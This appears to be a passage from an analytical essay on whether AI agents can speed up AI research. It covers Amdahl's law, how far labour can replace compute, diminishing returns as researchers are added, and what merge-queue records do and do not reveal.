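Even in ordinary engineering, people reject many of the changes agents propose. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) let the model search a Google repository with nearly 17,000 unit tests for performance problems, unattended for 11 hours. The run cut preparation time in long sessions by about 40% and made the first import of the package 21% faster. The engineers shipped two of the optimisations and rejected four in review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

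Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* offers an explanation for the pattern. It found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so laboratories can train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. Work that is hard to check may not have sped up as much. If so, the slow share, 1 − *s*, would consist largely of the tasks on which AI is improving least.

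Estimating *s* requires listing the tasks and measuring how long each takes. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, whose title refers to the US government's database of occupations, divides a frontier laboratory's research into six categories and over sixty tasks. It rates how far current AI automates each task on a scale from 0 to 5. Using these ratings in Amdahl's formula would also require the hours spent on each task.

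### Whether labour can replace compute

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much faster AI would progress if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on improving it. Experts disagree widely, and much of the disagreement is about compute, the processing power available for experiments.

People who expect a large acceleration start from the view that most AI research is software work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes it as finding optimisations in complex systems, designing and testing training experiments, and building interfaces, much of which is engineering. The researchers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and Epoch AI's test two years later suggests the same.

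Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. At σ = 0, experiments need compute and labour in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra GPUs add nothing. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Amdahl's formula is the same equation as a production function with σ = 0.5, if labour speeds up one share of the work and compute the other.

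Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending and staffing of four AI laboratories between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. Their other model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, gave about zero. The table shows what different values of σ would mean for a laboratory with fixed compute, if compute and labour start out equally important.

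| σ | Research speed with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

So the same laboratory records are compatible with both no acceleration and a 35-fold acceleration. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. A laboratory could, for example, randomly give some teams twice the usual compute and others twice the usual number of agents.

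How far agents can speed up research depends mainly on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If they can, agents could get more research out of each GPU-hour by testing ideas on small models, stopping bad runs early and catching bugs before a run starts. But the laboratory would still have to pay for full-scale runs to study any effects that appear only at that scale, however capable its agents are.

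### What happens as researchers are added

Researchers also get in each other's way more as their number grows. In a simple model, research output is proportional to *N*^κ, where *N* is the number of researchers and κ is at most 1. At κ = 1, a hundred times as many researchers do a hundred times the work. At κ = 0.75 they do 32 times as much, and at κ = 0.5 only ten times.

A team with a merge queue can estimate κ for its own coding. If twenty agents merge 70% more useful changes than ten, κ is log₂ 1.7, or 0.77, and a hundred agents would merge about 5.8 times as much as ten, not ten times as much. Part of this loss is avoidable. Sarkar's shared task log eliminated duplicated work, and Carlini's sixteen agents were all stuck on one compiler bug until a new test setup gave them different bugs to fix. Such evidence favours the view that agents will find ways round each limit.

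Discoveries also get harder as a field matures, and coordination can't prevent that. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* similarly argues that the easiest gains in AI go first. It cites Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a tool that lets agents repeatedly adjust a model's training and keep what helps. The improvements were real, but they included small adjustments to constants and even changes of random seed, and Karpathy found the agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

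The same piece quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in mathematics. AI has since proved far harder theorems, so an apparent shortage of easy problems can turn out to be a limit of the current models. But testing a proof takes no GPU experiments, and a computer can check each step, so progress in mathematics is better evidence about κ and the supply of ideas than about σ.

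### Where merge records help and where they are silent

Merge records provide evidence on parts of this dispute. They give the *k* in Amdahl's formula for writing and merging code, and they show how duplication grows with the size of a fleet. They also include one clear case of prediction replacing compute, in which better forecasts let Uber's redesigned merge queue roughly halve its test runs per change. Agents that predicted experiments equally well could cut a laboratory's GPU time by a similar share.

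Uber's predictor has more and clearer data to learn from than a research team's would. Uber's queue handles tens of thousands of changes a month, and each one either passes or fails. A laboratory that runs eight experiments a day collects about 240 results a month, many of them ambiguous.

Continuous integration records don't cover most of the other limits. An experiment that rules out a bad idea may be a team's most useful work that week, yet it may not lead to a merge. Two agents that run the same experiment cause no conflict in Git, so the wasted work never shows up as a failed merge. The log also doesn't show whether users liked a merged change or even noticed it.

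A team could fill some of these gaps by recording, for each project, when somebody chose the idea, when the first code merged, when each experiment started and finished, and when somebody decided what the result meant. After a few dozen projects, the team could calculate its own *s*. If code took 30% of the elapsed time, even an infinitely fast fleet would make its projects only 1.4 times as fast.
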